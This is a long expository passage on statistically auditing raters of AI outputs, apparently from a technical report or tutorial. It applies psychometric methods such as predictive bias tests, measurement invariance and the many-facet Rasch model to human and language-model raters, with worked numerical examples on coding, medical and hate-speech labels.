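If the stronger model wrote 80% of both the approved and the rejected coding answers, then 86% of approved code is good and 36% of rejected code is. If it wrote only 20% of each group of medical answers, then 74% of approved medical advice is good and 24% of rejected advice is. The slopes are both 0.50, but the intercepts differ by 0.12. Adding a variable S, equal to 1 for the stronger model, removes this gap, because the equation 0.20 + 0.50X + 0.20S then fits both content types.

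The dispute in psychology is similar. Aguinis and Culpepper hold that predictive bias violates equal treatment and should concern test users whichever group it favours. In *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*, Meade and Tonidandel (2010) argue that differing regression lines are not enough to show a problem with a test, and that removing the difference may be impossible in some cases and undesirable in others. The disagreement is partly about words. In the example, the prediction errors are real, and a developer who used the labels alone would trust medical answers too much, but this doesn't show that the rater treated medical answers differently.

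Aguinis and Culpepper don't deny that missing variables matter. They express a group's observed slope as

observed slope = true slope × reliability of the predictor + ν

where ν (the Greek letter nu) is the part of the slope that comes from variables the regression leaves out. In admissions these may include the opportunity to learn, academic advice and how demanding a student's courses were. If ν differs between groups, the slopes differ, and usually the intercepts too. The criterion can be at fault as well. Aguinis and Culpepper point out that teachers who grade one group leniently create an intercept difference, and experts who grade medical answers more harshly than code would do the same.

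Adding variables until the gap disappears can hide the errors an audit is meant to find. Suppose the medical answers fail more often because many state a dangerous dose. Adjusting for dangerous doses might remove the gap, but it would also hide the rater's failure to notice them, which was part of the job. A reasonable rule is to adjust only for features the rater couldn't see or wasn't asked to judge. That usually includes which model wrote the answer, since developers often hide it from raters, but not the dose.

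Missing variables may also explain why findings differ from place to place. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce compared hundreds of student cohorts at 176 colleges and universities. Differences in prediction between ethnic groups and between men and women varied from cohort to cohort, even after the researchers allowed for sample size, selective admission and differences in average scores. The line relating a rater's labels to outcomes may vary in the same way, so a line that a developer estimates from one model's outputs may not hold for the next model's.

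### Size of the difference and accuracy on new data

In a recent exchange about how to judge whether a difference in prediction matters, Dahlke and Sackett proposed updated standardised effect sizes in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021). They also argued for testing the combined score that an institution uses instead of each part separately. The differences were small by their measure. Across samples, predicted grades for minority students still tended to be higher than the grades they earned, a pattern researchers have long observed. The College Board, which runs the SAT, funded the work and supplied the data, and Sackett had consulted for it.

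The advice about combined scores also applies to labels. If a developer acts only on the average of three raters' scores, the audit should test that average rather than each rater separately, since one rater's harshness may offset another's leniency.

Effect sizes of this kind average the gap between two lines over the labels that one group received, then divide by the standard deviation of the outcomes. With A as the reference, B's line is 0.06 higher for approved answers and 0.11 higher for rejected ones. The average gap, weighted by how often B gives each verdict, is 0.095, and dividing by 0.5 gives an effect size of 0.19. C's gaps of −0.19 and +0.12 largely cancel, so its effect size is −0.07. Averaging the gaps without their signs gives effect sizes of 0.19 for B and 0.31 for C. An audit should report both versions, because the signed version alone would make B look like the bigger problem.

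In their reply, Aguinis and Culpepper object that Dahlke and Sackett presented their index as a complement to significance tests but then used it to decide whether bias exists. They add that a small average gap between the lines does not help an applicant who was wrongly rejected because of a low prediction. They propose testing which equation best predicts outcomes for people whose data were not used to fit it. Adding a necessary coefficient improves these predictions, but adding an unnecessary one makes them slightly worse because it fits chance patterns in the original sample.

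The simulation fitted the common-line, parallel-line and separate-line equations to one sample and scored each on another. One group made up 10% of each sample and had lower average test scores, and the slope for the other group was 0.5. With samples of 1,000, parallel lines predicted new cases better than separate lines, even though the true slopes differed by 0.07. With samples of 5,000, separate lines predicted better. The method therefore finds the equation that predicts best with the data available, which is not always the true one.

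Aguinis and Culpepper also used a shortcut that needs no second sample, the Akaike information criterion (AIC). For a regression with n cases and k estimated parameters:

AIC = n × [ln(2π) + ln(RSS/n) + 1] + 2k

RSS is the sum of the squared prediction errors. Each extra parameter adds a penalty of 2, and the best equation is the one with the lowest total. The comparison covered 247 cohorts of Black and white students and 264 of Latinx and white students, using a combined score from school grades and three SAT sections. In every cohort, separate lines had the lowest total and the common line had the highest.

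It is surprising that the AIC favoured separate lines at every college. The average cohort in the first comparison had about 120 Black and 1,230 white students, not far from the smaller simulated samples. In those samples, the AIC clearly favoured separate lines only when the slopes differed by about 0.16 or more, a third of the slope itself. The college result would therefore require large slope differences at almost every college, whereas the aptitude-test studies found significant differences in 2 of 72 cases. Those studies were smaller and used a different test and criterion, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the college analysis relies on the AIC, and predictions for students left out of the model fitting would be stronger evidence.

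For the three raters, the AIC supports the same conclusions as the earlier tests. If each had judged a separate batch, parallel lines would have a better AIC than the common line by about 4 points for A and B, and letting the slopes differ would reduce that advantage. For A and C, separate lines would be better by about 10 points. A developer with more data can check this directly by fitting the equations on some answers and predicting the outcomes of others. When raters share items, all the labels on an answer need to stay on the same side of the split, so that the outcomes used for checking have not already helped to fit the lines.

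## Testing whether raters use the scale in the same way

A regression line runs from a rater's label to the expected outcome. Measurement invariance concerns a different link, from an output's true quality to its label. It holds if outputs of equal true quality have the same chance of each label, whichever rater or content type is involved. Write θ for true quality, X for the label and G for the group:

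P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

*Measurement invariance within and between individuals* credits the general definition of invariance to the psychometrician Mellenbergh. Unlike the equation for equal prediction, this definition doesn't include the criterion, so a developer can test invariance without criterion data.

Raters A, B and C judged the same 200 coding answers, so they would approve about the same number if they used the same standard. A approved 90 and B only 63, so we can tell that their standards differ before anyone runs the code. C approved 100, which is close to A's total, so approval rates alone wouldn't reveal that C is less skilled. Detecting that takes several labels on each output, or several questions about it, from which a statistical model can estimate quality. That estimate would count any errors shared by all raters as part of quality. Invariance, which means using the scale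 in the same way, also doesn't guarantee that labels predict outcomes equally well. A rater can apply the same standard to all content and still give approvals that are more trustworthy on some content than on others.

### Levels of invariance

The traditional test, which *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes, fits a series of models with increasingly strict constraints. Suppose raters score each output on several questions, such as accuracy and clarity. The levels are then:

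- configural: the same questions reflect the same underlying quality in every group;
- metric: a given rise in quality raises the scores on each question by the same amount in every group;
- scalar: outputs of equal quality also get the same average scores in every group;
- strict: the random error around those averages is the same too.

A failure at the metric level resembles a difference in skill, and a failure at the scalar level resembles a difference in severity. Both failures also occur in surveys. *Does measurement invariance hold for the official Mexican multidimensional poverty measure?* gives the example of people in different states who are equally deprived but systematically answer a given question differently.

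*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) applied such tests to people who rated hate speech. It compared older with younger raters, and people who scored high with people who scored low on each of five personality traits. Strict invariance failed for both age and personality. Strict invariance can fail when groups differ only in how noisy their ratings are, so this result doesn't prove that the groups had different standards.

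These tests use factor analysis, usually on all the questions at once. *Scale length does matter* contrasts factor analysis with item response theory, where researchers usually check one question at a time and so can see which one fails.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The most widely used item response model for raters is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. A facet is anything that systematically affects the score. For each pair of neighbouring categories on the scale, the model gives the log-odds that a rater chooses the higher one:

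log(P(category k) / P(category k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Suppose a rater judges the accuracy of an answer as poor, fair, good or excellent, and the terms have these values:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Quality of the output | 1.0 |
| δ | Difficulty of the question: how hard it is to score well on accuracy | 0.2 |
| ρ | Severity of the rater | 0.5 |
| τₖ | Threshold for moving up to category k | −1 for fair, 0 for good, 1 for excellent |

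The log-odds are 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.3 for "fair" over "poor", 0.3 for "good" over "fair", and −0.7 for "excellent" over "good". To turn these into probabilities, we give "poor" a weight of 1 and multiply by e raised to each log-odds in turn to get the other weights. The weights are 1, 3.67, 4.95 and 2.46, which add up to 12.08, so the probability of "good" is 4.95/12.08, or 41%.

The first two rows below compare this rater with a lenient one who scores the same answer. The third adds a complication explained below.

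| | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | Average score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater (ρ = 0.5) | 8% | 30% | 41% | 20% | 2.7 |
| Lenient rater (ρ = −0.5) | 1% | 10% | 38% | 51% | 3.4 |
| Strict rater who is stricter still on medical advice | 26% | 43% | 26% | 6% | 2.1 |

The answer gains or loses about two-thirds of a point depending on who scores it. Once the model has estimated each rater's severity, a developer can subtract it and compare outputs by θ instead of raw scores, so raters don't need to agree. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* that two raters of very different severity should give different scores to the same comment. Their method requires each rater to interpret the questions consistently, so that a single severity estimate can describe how strictly that rater scores.

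In this model, a rater's severity is a single number that applies to every output and question. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the thing being measured, and don't change the model to remove it. Many other psychometricians would add terms until the model fits.

### When severity depends on the content

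Differential rater functioning means that a rater is stricter or more lenient on one kind of content than that rater's general severity implies. One extra term expresses it, for rater j and content type m:

log(P(category k) / P(category k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρⱼ − τₖ − βⱼₘ

In the last row of the table above, the strict rater has a β of 0.8 on medical advice. This multiplies the odds of each step up the scale by e^(−0.8), or 0.45. For an answer of the same quality, the chance of a "good" or "excellent" rating drops from 61% to 32%.

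The term can only show that a rater differs from the others. If every rater were 0.8 stricter on medical advice, the labels would be the same as if the medical answers were 0.8 worse, and the model would estimate lower quality for those answers. An outside measure of the answers' quality could separate the two explanations.

### Why raters must overlap

General severity is relative for the same reason. Adding 1 to every output's quality and 1 to every rater's severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't determine where zero is. Analysts usually set the zero point by making an average zero, such as the pool's average severity. A severity of 0.5 then means half a unit stricter than the average rater in that pool, and the same person would have a lower severity in a stricter pool. Analysts can instead anchor the scale with a set of outputs whose quality values are held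 fixed from an earlier analysis.

If one team labels only code, another labels only medical advice, and medical advice gets lower scores, the medical team may be stricter or the medical answers may be worse. More data of this kind can't show which. If some outputs go to both teams, the differences between their scores on those outputs show how much stricter one team is. Two raters can also be compared through a third who shares outputs with each of them, but this is less precise. If each direct comparison has a standard error of 0.3, the indirect one has a standard error of about 0.42 (√(0.3² + 0.3²)). Without any overlap, a developer has to rely on random assignment of outputs to raters.

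Kennedy and colleagues had to link 11,143 raters, who labelled 50,070 social media comments for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They sorted the comments into groups of four that covered a range of hatefulness, and put each group into four different batches. Each rater's batch had 20 of these comments plus six from a shared reference set, which covered six levels of hatefulness. The shared comments and overlapping batches connected all the raters in a single network, and the mix of comments ensured that nobody saw only mild or only extreme ones. Although each rater labelled just 26 comments, the estimated reliability of the severity figures was 94%, partly because raters answered ten questions about each comment.

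### Re-ranking the models that wrote summaries

Raters' severity could change which AI model looks best. To check this, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish re-analyzed OpenAI's summary ratings (6,312 ratings by 15 raters) with the many-facet Rasch model.

At least two raters had scored 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These figures are low partly because raters often gave the top score of seven, which raises the agreement expected by chance. On accuracy, raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time.

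Most raters had a severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three, including Rater 10, were mostly severe. Rater 10 also stood out for apparently favouring the middle of the scale. This version of the model gives each rater separate thresholds, and Rater 10's were unusually far apart. Moving the outer thresholds further apart puts more labels in the middle categories. In the earlier example, moving them from −1 and 1 to −3 and 3 raises the share of "fair" and "good" labels from 71% to 95%. One passage in the paper instead links a preference for the middle to closely spaced thresholds, which conflicts with this calculation and with the paper's interpretation of Rater 10.

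T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest average raw score of the AI models. Another model trained on examples came second, and one that OpenAI had trained on human preferences came third. After the adjustment, the third-placed model moved to first and a smaller model trained on human preferences came second, both ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

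That explanation is doubtful, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A rater who is equally strict with all 19 lowers every source's average by a similar amount, which should hardly affect the ranking. Raters may have been stricter with some sources than with others, but the analysis could also have changed the ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate statistical model for each source, because they could not estimate a joint model with a term for the source. They mention no anchor linking the 19 scales. If each scale has its own zero, quality estimates from different scales are not directly comparable.

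The data are also sparse, with an average of about 22 ratings for each combination of rater and source (6,312 / (15 × 19)) and only one rater for many summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept. It can't show whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate than the original, because it has no criterion to compare them against, such as an independent count of factual errors.

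*SummEval*, another set of summary ratings, has more overlap, with eight human raters for 1,600 summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fits one Rasch model to the human scores and another to scores from 17 language models. It then measures how far the actual scores for each summary and question are from those the fitted model predicts. Large gaps point to summaries on which raters depart from their usual pattern. The human and language-model estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but the sizes of their gaps correlated at only 0.15. So people and language models tend to depart from their usual patterns on different summaries, even where they roughly agree on which summaries are good.

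### Raters' identities and the targets of hate speech

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested human raters in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus for differential rater functioning. Higher scores in this corpus mean more hatefulness, so a rater with high "severity" is reluctant to call a comment hateful. A strict safety rater does the opposite, so "reluctance" is a clearer term here.

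They fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, keeping the difficulty of the questions fixed. For each of the 4,276 Black or white raters who had labelled both kinds, they subtracted reluctance on the first kind from reluctance on the second. A positive result means the rater flags comments about Black people more readily than comments about white people. The median was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. A typical Black rater therefore had 1.42 times the odds of moving up a category when an equally hateful comment was about Black people rather than white people, and a typical white rater had 0.97 times the odds.

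Holding the questions' difficulty constant doesn't set the zero point of reluctance, because a shift in all raters' reluctance could still look like a difference between the two sets of comments. The gap of 0.38 between the groups is therefore more trustworthy than either median. Both groups varied widely, and each included people who leaned in either direction. Differences by political ideology were statistically clearer than those by race. Liberals were more willing than conservatives to flag comments about Black people.

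A second method gave each rater an interaction term like β. These terms correlated at 0.77 with the first method's results, but most were not significantly different from zero. The data contained 27,019 labels on these comments, or at most about six per rater, which is too few to estimate one person's term precisely. A third method estimated a term for each pairing of the rater's racial group with the targeted group. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more inclined to flag comments about their own group, but Latinx raters were not, although there were many of them.

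Agreement statistics did not reveal the pattern, because agreement was about the same among Black raters, among white raters, and across the whole pool.

None of this shows which group judged the comments correctly. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because they think there is no true label to deviate from. But they recommend helping majority raters become as sensitive as minority raters, on the grounds that majority raters lack the relevant experience. That recommendation depends on a view about whose judgement should count, which the model can't confirm.

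### Model raters on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values from human raters, so they could measure how readily each model flags comments relative to those raters. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily (a correlation of 0.52), which put them closer to people.

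The models' reluctance varied by question. Given their general reluctance, they were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but mostly less likely to say that it dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 65% of people said that a comment using profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models.

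How readily the models flagged a comment also depended on the group it targeted, and 82 of the 126 interaction terms between a model and a group were significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale implied, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Part of these gaps may come from the human raters who set the scale, since any tendency they shared would be built into it.

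Invariance can also fail when only the questionnaire changes. Reversing the order of the questions made most models more reluctant, and the effect was significant for the four least capable. For the most affected model, the odds of moving up a category fell by almost half.

Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether the response categories worked. On a working scale, each step up has a higher threshold than the one before. Suppose instead that the threshold is 1 between "neither" and "agree" but −1 between "agree" and "strongly agree". "Agree" is then never the most likely of the three answers. For a comment midway between the two thresholds, the probabilities are 42% for "neither", 16% for "agree" and 42% for "strongly agree". A small increase in hatefulness can change the most likely answer from "neither" directly to "strongly agree", so "agree" does little to mark a level between them.

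The models' thresholds were out of order in this way on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed with each other more closely than people did on the violence question. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, was 0.76, compared with 0.70 for people. Raters can agree closely even when they all skip the middle categories of a scale. The usual remedy is to merge categories. Human raters had similar trouble with the genocide question, and the corpus's creators reduced its five responses to two.

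### Raters who differ in skill or change over time

The basic Rasch model has no term for skill. As Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025), in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, explain, it assumes that every rater is competent, because better work always has a higher chance of passing, and two raters with the same pass rate get the same severity. A generalised version multiplies quality by a slope for each rater. For an approve/reject verdict:

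log-odds of approval = aᵣθ − δ − ρᵣ

where aᵣ is the skill of rater r. Take two raters with a severity of 0 and a question with a difficulty of 0. If one has a slope of 1, that rater approves an output with a quality of 2 about 88% of the time and one with a quality of −2 about 12% of the time. A rater with a slope of 0.2 approves them 60% and 40% of the time. Both approve half of these outputs, so the basic model would treat them as the same.

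Raters' skill can also vary by topic. Wang, Wu and Qiu combined slope and severity into one index and applied it to raters who marked essays on four topics. The raters did best on essays about family and worst on those about sport, and individual raters had different strong and weak topics. Because the index includes severity, a low value on sport could partly reflect raters marking those essays too strictly or too leniently.

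Raters may also change as they work, which is called rater drift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) models two such changes. The first is a carry-over effect, in which a rater's severity depends on the quality of the previous item. If a rater's coefficient is 0.3 and the previous item had a quality of 2, the rater is on average 0.6 stricter on the next one, and the odds of each step up the scale fall by 45%. If the coefficient is negative, the rater is more generous after a good item. The second is a change in how sharply raters distinguish good items from bad ones, which may improve as they warm up and decline as they tire. The model estimates this trend as an average across raters, so it can show that labels late in a session are less informative, but not which raters tired most. Both estimates require a record of the order in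 which each rater saw the items.

Slow drift in raters' severity can hide real progress. Suppose a developer's model improves by 0.5 between January and March while the raters become 0.5 stricter. The average score stays about the same. If the raters score some January outputs again in March, mixed in with the new ones, the January outputs will get lower scores than before, which shows that the raters have changed. The old outputs then serve as an anchor for the new ones, provided the raters don't recognise the old ones.

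## Why an equally good rater predicts differently on different content

Rater A approved 80% of the correct coding answers and 10% of the incorrect ones in a batch where half the answers were correct. Suppose A now judges 200 answers from a weaker model, of which only 20 are correct, and keeps the same two rates. A approves 16 of the 20 correct answers and 18 of the 180 incorrect ones.

| | 100 of 200 correct | 20 of 200 correct |
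|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 89% | 47% |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct (intercept) | 18% | 2% |
| Slope | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Odds ratio | 36 | 36 |

A hasn't changed between the batches, but a developer would think A had become worse if they looked at the slope or the correlation, and better if they looked at accuracy. A's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 8 (80%/10%), whatever those odds were beforehand. In the first batch it raises them from 1 to 8, a probability of 89%. In the second it raises them from 1/9 to 8/9, a probability of 47%.

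Sensitivity, specificity, d′ and c don't change with the base rate, because they are calculated from how often the rater approves correct answers and how often the rater approves incorrect ones. The odds ratio, which is the odds that an approved answer is correct divided by the odds that a rejected one is, doesn't change either. This is a reason to prefer the logistic model to a straight line when comparing content types. The model's slope for A is the logarithm of the odds ratio. That slope is 3.58 in both batches, and the change in base rate affects only the intercept.

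A developer can also work backwards from stable error rates to an unknown base rate:

base rate = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A approved 34 of the 200 answers, or 17%, so the estimate is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70 = 10%, which is correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to AI judges. The formula works poorly for weak raters, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, because the denominator is close to zero. An error of one percentage point in the approval rate shifts the estimate by 1.4 points for A, but by 10 points for a rater whose sensitivity and specificity are both 55%.

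The formula also requires error rates measured on one set of items to hold on another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this assumption for AI judges because developers commonly use the same judge and prompt for both sets. But a rater who doesn't change can still have different error rates on different content.

### When more answers are borderline

Sensitivity is an average over all good answers, and a rater is more likely to reject a barely good answer than a clearly good one. Suppose A approves 95% of clearly good answers and 65% of barely good ones. If the two are equally common, A's sensitivity is 80%. Suppose A also approves 18% of barely bad answers and 2% of clearly bad ones, which average 10% if those are equally common too. A has the same four rates on medical advice, where more answers are borderline, and on legal advice, where the average answer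 is worse.

| | Chance that A approves | Code | Medical advice | Legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good answers | 95% | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Barely good answers | 65% | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Barely bad answers | 18% | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| Clearly bad answers | 2% | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| **Result:** sensitivity | | 80% | 71% | 73% |
| Specificity | | 90% | 85% | 91% |
| Share of approved answers that are good | | 89% | 83% | 67% |
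| Share of rejected answers that are bad | | 82% | 75% | 93% |
| Odds ratio | | 36 | 14 | 27 |

Rater A treats equally good answers identically in all three columns, so measurement invariance holds. But every summary in the lower half of the table changes, including the odds ratio. A's d′ also falls, from 2.12 on code to 1.60 on medical advice and 1.94 on legal advice. Only A's chance of approving an answer of a given quality stays the same. A developer needs a graded criterion to measure that chance, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

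*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly argues that, in decisions about people, differences in error rates between groups reveal more about how risk is distributed in each group than about how good the decisions are.

### Equal treatment and unequal error rates

The result for legal advice follows a general rule. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, considered a test used to accept or reject people from two groups. Their proof has five premises, stated here for outputs:

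1. True quality is a single continuous quantity. It follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread but a different average.
2. An output is good if its true quality is above a fixed cut-off.
3. The score rises in a straight line with true quality, plus random error that also follows a bell curve and has the same spread at every level of quality.
4. The line and the spread of the error are the same in both groups, so measurement invariance holds.
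5. Both groups have the same pass mark.

The group with the higher average therefore has higher sensitivity, and a larger share of its accepted outputs are good. The other group has higher specificity, and a larger share of its rejected outputs are bad. Borsboom et al. call equality on all four measures "selection invariance". Several colleagues they asked had expected measurement invariance to guarantee it.

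Most mistakes happen near the cut-off. In one example, everyone is good enough to pass, but the test wrongly rejects 16% of people one unit above the cut-off and 2% of those two units above it, regardless of group. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other are at the lower level, the test rejects 13% of the first group and 5% of the second. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that is absent within every subgroup appears when the subgroups are combined.

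The differences can be large. Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size whose averages were one standard deviation apart, and accepted the top 5% or 25% overall. Sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of accepted people who were suitable differed by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable.

Borsboom and colleagues also covered groups that differ in spread, but part of that result was wrong. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected it. What matters is how far each group's average is above the cut-off, divided by that group's spread:

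(average quality − cut-off) / spread

If this figure is at least as high for the group with the smaller spread, the group with the larger spread has the higher specificity and the larger share of rejections that are right. The 2008 paper stated the reverse. In the table, code and medical advice are both centred on the cut-off, so the figure is 0 for each. Code has the larger spread and the higher specificity, 90% against 85%. The original paper had also set the cut-off at zero, which made it seem that the ratio of average to spread mattered in itself.

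Heesen and Romeijn also showed that the conflict requires only that the chance of acceptance rises with quality in the same way in both groups, and that quality follows one of a broad family of distributions that includes the bell curve and the uniform distribution. The rating doesn't have to be a numerical score, so the result covers approve/reject labels. They distinguish this result from better-known work on algorithmic fairness by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova, which holds sensitivity and specificity fixed and lets the base rate change, as in A's batch with 20 correct answers.

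A developer can reduce the differences by sending borderline outputs to more raters, whatever the content type. This adapts a suggestion by Borsboom and colleagues to give extra test questions to anyone who scores near the cut-off, whichever group they belong to. If three raters like A judged each borderline answer in the table and their errors were independent, a majority vote would narrow the gap in sensitivity between code and medical advice from 9 points to 7, and the gap in specificity from 5 to 2. The developer would first have to identify the borderline answers, perhaps from raters' scores or stated confidence.

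### A gap between regression lines without any bias

The psychometrician Roger Millsap found a similar conflict between measurement invariance and equal regression lines. His *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives conditions under which intercepts differ even though neither the test nor the criterion is biased.

The simplest case takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a rater's score is an answer's true quality plus random error, and the outcome rises by b for each point of true quality. Both relations are the same for two content types, but average quality is d points higher in one. The score's reliability within each type is r. Because a high score is partly luck, the best estimate of true quality lies between the score and the average for that type:

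expected quality = r × score + (1 − r) × average quality of the type

Multiplying by b gives the expected outcome:

expected outcome = b × r × score + b × (1 − r) × average quality of the type

The first term is the same for both types. The second differs by b(1 − r)d, which is the gap between the two intercepts. With b = 0.5, r = 0.8 and d = 1, the gap is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. If average quality is 5 for code and 4 for medical advice, a score of 6 implies an expected quality of 5.8 for code and 5.6 for medical advice. The expected outcomes are then 2.9 and 2.8. A single line for both types would predict outcomes too high for medical advice, even though the rater scored both types by the same standard.

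The gap disappears if the scores contain no random error or the averages are equal. The slopes also differ if true quality varies more in one kind of content than in the other, because the slope is b × r and the reliability r falls when true quality varies less. If the error has a variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.8 when quality has a variance of 1, but 0.5 when quality has a variance of 0.25. The slopes are then 0.40 and 0.25. A developer who filters out the worst medical answers before raters see them could produce such a difference without any change in the raters.

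Borsboom and colleagues suggest that this effect may partly explain why admissions tests tend to overpredict minority students' grades. That explanation requires the groups to really differ, on average, in what the test measures. The researchers acknowledge that the groups may not differ, or that there may be other causes.

The regression lines would match only if the rater were biased. In the example, the rater would have to score medical answers 0.25 points lower than equally good code, since (1 − r)d/r = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A developer who rewarded raters for equal regression lines would reward this bias.

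### Checking the regression in both directions

Predicting scores from outcomes gives a second gap that seems to contradict the first, though random error causes both. Suppose half the variance in outcomes within each content type is random error. Among answers with the same outcome, code then scores 0.5 points higher on average than medical advice. The rater therefore seems too harsh on medical advice, even though the same rater seems too generous to it when answers with equal scores are compared.

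*A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis that Millsap supervised, describes how to use this pattern as a check. If measurement is invariant and the slopes are equal, the group with the higher average must have the higher intercept in both directions. If the rater in the example were a full point too harsh on medical advice, its intercept would be 0.3 higher than the other group's when scores predict outcomes, but 1.5 lower when outcomes predict scores. This mismatch would reveal the harshness. But harshness of less than 0.25 points would not reverse either gap, so a biased rater could still pass the check.

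### What hit rates leave out

Researchers who study discrimination often compare how well decisions turn out for different groups. For instance, if police searches of one group find contraband less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence. The share of searches that find contraband is called the hit rate, which is different from the hit rate in signal detection theory.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which this comparison fails. Officers search every driver who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers therefore succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50%, although the officers use the same threshold for both. This problem is called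 infra-marginality. The success rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, while the threshold affects only those close to it. Similarly, if 75% of a safety rater's flags on chemistry answers are right and only 50% of those on political speech are, the rater may still require the same amount of evidence for both.

Comparing search rates as well as hit rates helps reveal different thresholds. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that if officers search one group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, they are using a lower threshold for that group, provided a condition on the two groups' risks holds. Under a common threshold, officers would search a group that carried contraband more often at a higher rate, but those searches would succeed at least as often. A group that carried it less often would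 have a lower hit rate, but officers wouldn't search it more.

The condition is that, as risk rises, the ratio of people from one group to people from the other at each risk level only rises or only falls. This tends to hold when both groups are about equally easy to judge. Simoiu and colleagues give an example of what can happen when it doesn't hold. Officers search 71% of one group and 64% of the other, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These figures could mean that the first group faces a lower search threshold than the second (30% against 35%), but they also fit a higher one (30% against 25%) if guilt is easier to recognise in the second group.

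Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police stops. When they applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies, it indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 of them. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people. The condition is less plausible across types of content, because raters may recognise errors in code much more easily than errors in medical advice.

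### Which equality to ask for

Even a correct test of thresholds may set a requirement that an audit of raters shouldn't. In this research, equal treatment means acting at the same probability in every group. Rater A doesn't do that, because A keeps the same standard whatever the base rate. Under the signal detection model, an answer that just meets A's standard has a 61% chance of being correct when half of all answers are correct, but a 15% chance when a tenth are. To restore the 61%, A would have to raise the standard until A approved only 42% of correct answers instead of 80%, and would then be treating equally good answers differently depending on the base rate.

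Borsboom and colleagues think test bias should be defined in terms of measurement invariance. They argue that equal prediction depends on an arbitrary choice of which criterion to use and when to measure it, and can require unequal scores for people of equal ability. The case for equal prediction is practical. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* that institutions select people by their observed scores, so some researchers think predictions should also be judged on those scores.

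For labels, the two aims can be separated. An audit to decide whether to retrain or dismiss a rater should test whether the rater treats equally good outputs alike, because the rater doesn't control how good the outputs are. A developer who uses the labels needs accurate predictions and can fit a separate line for each content type. The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, makes a similar distinction for tests. He accepts using group averages for a diagnosis, where accuracy matters most, but not in a contest between people. Most outputs aren't in a contest, though political speech may be an exception if the developer has promised to treat opposing views alike.

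A regression gap alone can't show whether the rater is unreliable. *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* (Millsap and Meredith, 1992) concludes that studies using only observed measures can't generally establish either bias or its absence.

### Testing measurement and prediction together

A joint test also models true quality. Millsap's version fits one model to both the scores and the outcomes, and lets only average quality differ between the groups. If the model fits, the difference in average quality is enough to explain the gap between the intercepts.

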